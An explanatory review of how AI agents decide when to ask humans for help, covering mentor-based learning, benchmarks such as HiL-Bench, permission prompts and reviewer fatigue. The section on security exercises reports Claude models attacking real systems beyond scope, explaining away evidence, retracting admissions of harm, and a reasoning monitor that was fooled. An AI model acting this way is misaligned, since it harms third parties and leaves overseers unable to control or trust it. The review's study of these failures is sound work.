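Asking also helps when the mentor sometimes errs. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, show that the number of samples needed to learn from a noisy mentor's demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task. One reason is that long demonstrations without errors are rare. If each action has a 70% chance of being right, only about one 50-step demonstration in 56 million contains no error. An agent that can ask could instead ask about the first step several times to work out the right action, then move on to the second.

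Their algorithm asks only when the models that fit the earlier answers disagree about the best action. The bound on the number of questions depends on the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no answer follows from the ones before it. This dimension is about n for linear rules, ignoring logarithms, and about 2ⁿ for the rules with one exceptional string of n bits, as are the question counts for agents that ask when hypotheses disagree. Sekhari and colleagues prove that a dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

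### Learning when to hand over

An agent could also learn from experience when help is worth asking for. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, trained an agent to find objects in simulated houses. The agent could ask an assistant for its own location, the goal's location, or an easier goal on the way. With this help, it succeeded up to seven times as often in unseen houses as it did alone. But the agent had practised with the assistant, and in many applications the expert is too expensive to practise with.

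*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) therefore studies an agent that never meets the expert before it needs help. The final version of the paper, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen et al., 2025), calls this problem YRC-0, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". A novice has mastered its training tasks, and an expert has mastered the different tasks used for testing. At every step of a test task, a coordination policy decides which of the two acts. The benchmark covers 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games that the agents see as pixels, and 5 tasks for a robot arm.

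For each step under the expert's control, the agent loses a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always asks the expert ends up with a net reward close to zero. The final measure combines the results for several values of α.

The designer can't tune a threshold on the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the novice and expert on the training tasks, using a weakened copy of the novice as the novice and the novice itself as the expert. They used this simulation to choose thresholds for five confidence scores and for Deep SVDD, a novelty score that measures how far a network places an input from the centre of the familiar inputs. They also tuned a method that asks for help at random.

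Danesh and colleagues tested 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, and no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. To approximate the best possible policy, they trained a network by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with access to the expert. The simple scores often performed far worse than this network, particularly in the video games and robot tasks.

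To find the cause, the researchers replaced one part of the process at a time. Choosing thresholds by true test performance instead of the rehearsal made little difference in most environments. Replacing the simple rules with networks trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments, so a single score with a single threshold was often too crude a rule, even when well tuned. In 15 environments, the trained networks also did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal values or outputs. The novice had learned to do its tasks, and its features didn't make it easy to tell when it needed help.

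These results don't rule out better novelty scores, since Deep SVDD ran with its default settings. Also, the experts were programs that answered immediately. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation for a software library built on the same problem, still describes using the expert very sparingly as an open challenge.

### Questions that come too late

An agent can ask for help as soon as an input looks unfamiliar and still ask too late. Suppose a car trained on dry roads enters an icy bend at its usual speed. The approach looks ordinary, so the novelty score stays low. The score rises when the car begins to slide, but by then even an expert driver may be unable to keep it on the road, so the car needs help before it sets its speed for the bend.

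Waiting for an answer adds to the danger in a moving car, which travels about 140 metres in five seconds at 100 km/h. Robots in a laboratory can usually stand still while they wait. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots spent an average of 26 out of 350 steps waiting, which slowed them down but did no damage. In the ring task, some questions came after an error, for instance when the ring was already stuck against the side of the cylinder, but a person could still free it.

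Goel and colleagues' agent tries to stop before it would first depart from the mentor's behaviour. Their measure ignores whatever happens after the agent stops, so it treats stopping as safe. That is often true for a car, which can pull over, but not for an aircraft about to touch down.

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues can cover delayed harm only if the safety of an action accounts for any later catastrophe it makes unavoidable. Driving at the usual speed is then much less safe on the icy approach than on the dry one. For local generalization to hold with a moderate L, the agent's distance measure must place the two approaches far apart while the ice is still ahead. If the agent can't see the ice from there, no threshold on the current input can make it ask for help in time.

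ThriftyDAgger's risk score is more forward-looking than its novelty score because it estimates the chance of success before the robot carries out its proposed action. It could in principle flag a dangerous speed on a familiar road. But Hoque and colleagues trust the estimate only near states on which they trained it, so it isn't a reliable way to predict a slide on ice if the robot has never encountered ice.

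## Language-model agents and the people who answer them

An agent built on a language model works mostly with text. It reads a request, opens files, runs commands, and may send messages or spend money. Its input at each step includes everything it has read and done so far in the task.

### Almost every input is new

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, the number of possible inputs is

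100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000

Each action adds text to the input, so an agent almost never sees exactly the same input twice, even within one task. If it asked a person whenever it hadn't seen the exact input before, it would ask at almost every step.

Counting how many tokens have changed doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent has often deleted old records from a database called "test-2" with the user's approval, and a new request names "prod-2", the database that real customers use. Perhaps one token in 100,000 has changed, but deleting the records would now be a disaster. A new date, user name and list of files could change thousands of tokens without affecting the right action. A useful distance measure would put the "test-2" and "prod-2" requests far apart and ignore the dates, but as with the 3 mm spots, its designer would already have to know which differences matter.

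*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark for agents that plan with incomplete information. The benchmark hides facts from the agent and values each one by how much it matters to the decision. Some hidden facts would tell the agent more about its situation without changing the best plan, so asking about them wastes the user's time.

### How agents decide to ask now

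Designers currently use four main methods to make an agent ask:

- **Instructions.** The designer or user writes into the prompt when the agent should ask.
- **Training.** Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trains them to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).
- **Fixed approval points.** The software around the model stops before certain kinds of action and waits for a person to approve them. This was long the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
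- **A separate monitor.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user.

None of these methods computes a novelty score. Instructions and training may lead an agent to ask about some unfamiliar situations, but only because those situations also seem ambiguous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between approving actions one by one and trusting an automated check they can't easily inspect.

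A user's list of commands that no longer need approval is the closest thing to the hospital agent's store of answered cases. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule adding to such a list. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which amounts to allowing any command. One answer then covers almost the whole space, so nearly every command counts as familiar.

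Even a rule for one exact command can be too broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. The same command can therefore be harmless in one project and destructive in another, and an agent that compares only the commands can't tell the difference.

Anthropic also published data on why Claude Code stops, using Claude to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

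| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Unfamiliarity isn't among these common reasons. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

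### Tasks with missing details

In April 2026, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues released *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether agents ask when they lack information. They took 300 tasks from existing tests, half database queries and half software repairs, and introduced three to five gaps into each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing required details, 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of how short a quick stop is.

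The agent can call a tool named ask_human, which uses another language model to check whether the question concerns one of the gaps. If it does, the tool returns the missing information; otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the details.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, the share of gaps the agent resolved, and the share of its questions that were relevant.

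| Task and model | Success with full information | Success when the agent must ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

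Asking about everything doesn't score well either, because the benchmark grades asking by Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the last two columns. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with fifty questions scores 14.5%.

The GPT models mostly didn't detect the gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude often detected that something was missing but didn't act on it. In 45% of what Elfeki and colleagues classed as its alignment failures on database tasks, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked more questions on database tasks, but they were often too broad to get the missing detail.

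Every model resolved fewer than half of the gaps in software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues attribute this to the models' familiarity with ordinary software engineering, which leads them to fill a gap with common practice when they need to ask.

HiL-Bench tests how agents handle missing information, which is related to novelty but distinct from it. Counting pit stops is an ordinary database query, so it shouldn't trigger a novelty detector, yet the agent can't know which cutoff the user has in mind. Conversely, a user may give complete instructions for a program unlike any the agent has seen. The pit stop problem is closer to disagreement among hypotheses, because cutoffs of two and three seconds both fit the request but give different counts.

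Training can make a model better at asking for missing information. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, adding 0.3 to its reward for each question about a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new database tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and its success rate from 11% to 24%. Training on database tasks alone also improved its asking on software tasks, so it had learned more than which database details tend to be missing.

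A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), tested complete products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents succeeded 80 to 90% of the time with full information, and at most about 30% of the time when they had to ask for missing details. Instructions made a large difference, but the effect varied by product. Telling Codex that it would fail unless it asked, and no longer letting it infer answers from existing code, raised its success rate from 7% to 53%. The same changes raised Claude Code's only from 3% to 12%, and it reached 15% with the best instructions found for it.

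Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark lists a top score of 79.7, for Meta's Muse Wonder, well above the best spring results on either success or Ask-F1. Every task in the benchmark contains gaps, so it can't measure how often an agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete.

### A familiar exercise with one new fact

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and no person took part.

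Anthropic runs such exercises regularly, and most of what the models saw was familiar: a fictional company, a target and a secret to find. But some of the systems belonged to real organisations, which was new.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. To test whether the model could have recognised the situation, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it the results from the run one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet, and had explained the rest as part of the simulation or ignored the question. The input therefore contained evidence of novelty that the model could interpret correctly in isolation, but the context led it to a different conclusion.

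Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, clearer signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model said they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet always made it abandon its plan, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the reruns. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. As with Claude's failures on HiL-Bench, the model's doubt didn't determine what it did.

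Reminders quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a message restating which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. An instruction such as "ask if the situation is new" could also become less effective during a long task, although Anthropic didn't test that instruction.

Another of the models behaved very differently when it was told it could stop. In the original exercise, its original target shut down during the run, and the model went looking for it on the real internet. It had nobody to ask and no option to end the task without penalty. Anthropic reran the episode with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if something was wrong with the environment. Every time, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

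In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

### People who approve almost everything

Even if an agent asks at the right moment, the question helps only if the person answering pays attention. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about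 5% after 50 or more requests.

Most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the product's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the check still lets 11% through.

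In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but some people report it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default, but 63.6% said they checked unexpected requests more closely. An agent that asked only about new situations might benefit from this closer checking, unless it raised so many false alarms that its questions became routine.

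*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action.

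People who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The group with the model blocked 53.9%. The model had detected all seven unrequested actions and referred them to people, who approved the rest. The group with rules blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

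In Yan's study, the group that answered the most questions did best, which doesn't fit the idea that every extra question makes people less careful. But 18 requests in about ten minutes is a short session, and in Anthropic's experiment, rejection rates were lowest after at least 50 requests.

The guarantees for agents with mentors assume that an answer reveals what the mentor would really do. If a tired doctor approves a wrong action, the hospital agent stores the approval and later treats similar cases as familiar. One careless answer can cause many errors without the agent asking again. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as evidence of stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

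### Limited attention and lost practice

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to work out what happens when attention runs down. After ℓ requests, a reviewer with capacity C catches a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, 60% after 45 requests and 20% from 65 onwards. Turan simulated this with 125 coding actions, chosen to be hard to judge. When an automated guard sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, the lowest share in the simulation, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything.

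This result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers get worse with every request beyond their capacity, and Turan didn't fit the formula to real people. The formula still illustrates how false alarms can lead reviewers to mishandle questions about something new. With the detector that sends a mentor 109 questions a day, nine of them about something new, a mentor with a capacity of 25 would handle only about five of the nine properly if those nine were spread evenly through the day.

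Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions as safe, and the cautious one rated 45 as safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but if they differ at all, the agent's stored answers depend on which reviewer gave them.

The mentor may also lose skill over months and years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. The paper reviews research linking heavy use of automation to weaker vigilance and critical thinking. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less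 well. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation or from chatbots, so their paper doesn't establish how quickly people who supervise agents lose skill.

If skills do decline, a rule that succeeds in asking rarely weakens the help it relies on. An agent that reads 1,000 scans a day and asks about 0.1% of them leaves the doctor with one scan a day, probably an unusual one. The doctor no longer sees the ordinary scans that would make the odd one stand out. The proofs assume a fixed mentor policy, so they don't account for this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. In a hospital, maintaining skills would mean having doctors read some scans that the agent could have handled alone.

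New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This kind of supervision relies on the person to notice a new situation, so it works only if they are watching.

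### Three rules for asking

A designer could have the agent ask before any irreversible action, or whenever its instructions are incomplete, rather than when a situation is new.

| When the agent asks | Needless questions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is new | New situations in which the usual action is right | Familiar-looking tasks with one decisive change, and dangerous actions the agent has taken before |
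| The action is irreversible | Permanent actions that the user clearly wants | Wrong work that leads to no irreversible step, and actions whose effects the agent misjudges |
| The instructions are incomplete | Missing details that don't affect the result | Complete instructions that are wrong or rest on a false assumption |

If an agent asks only before irreversible actions, the number of questions depends on how often those actions occur, not on how many inputs are possible, so it avoids the exponential growth. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But somebody still has to recognise those actions by predicting their effects, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations, so novelty still matters. The rule would also do little for the pit stop query, where the agent returns a wrong number.

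The security exercises show how the rules can complement each other. Little about the task looked new, but the instructions didn't state which systems were in scope, and an agent that asked might have stopped in time. Asking only about what the instructions left out wouldn't have exposed the false claim that there was no internet access. Anthropic found that auto mode's monitor for risky actions would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

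Using all three rules together would catch more, but the same person would have to divide their attention among all the questions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests confirming the goal and scope before work begins, then letting low-risk actions proceed while risky ones wait for approval. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. People therefore seem to engage more with larger questions, though they may also have more reasons to object to a plan.

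However, a discussion at the start can't replace questions during the work. When Elfeki and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about database tasks, it found 61% of the gaps if it could look at the database and 11% if it couldn't.
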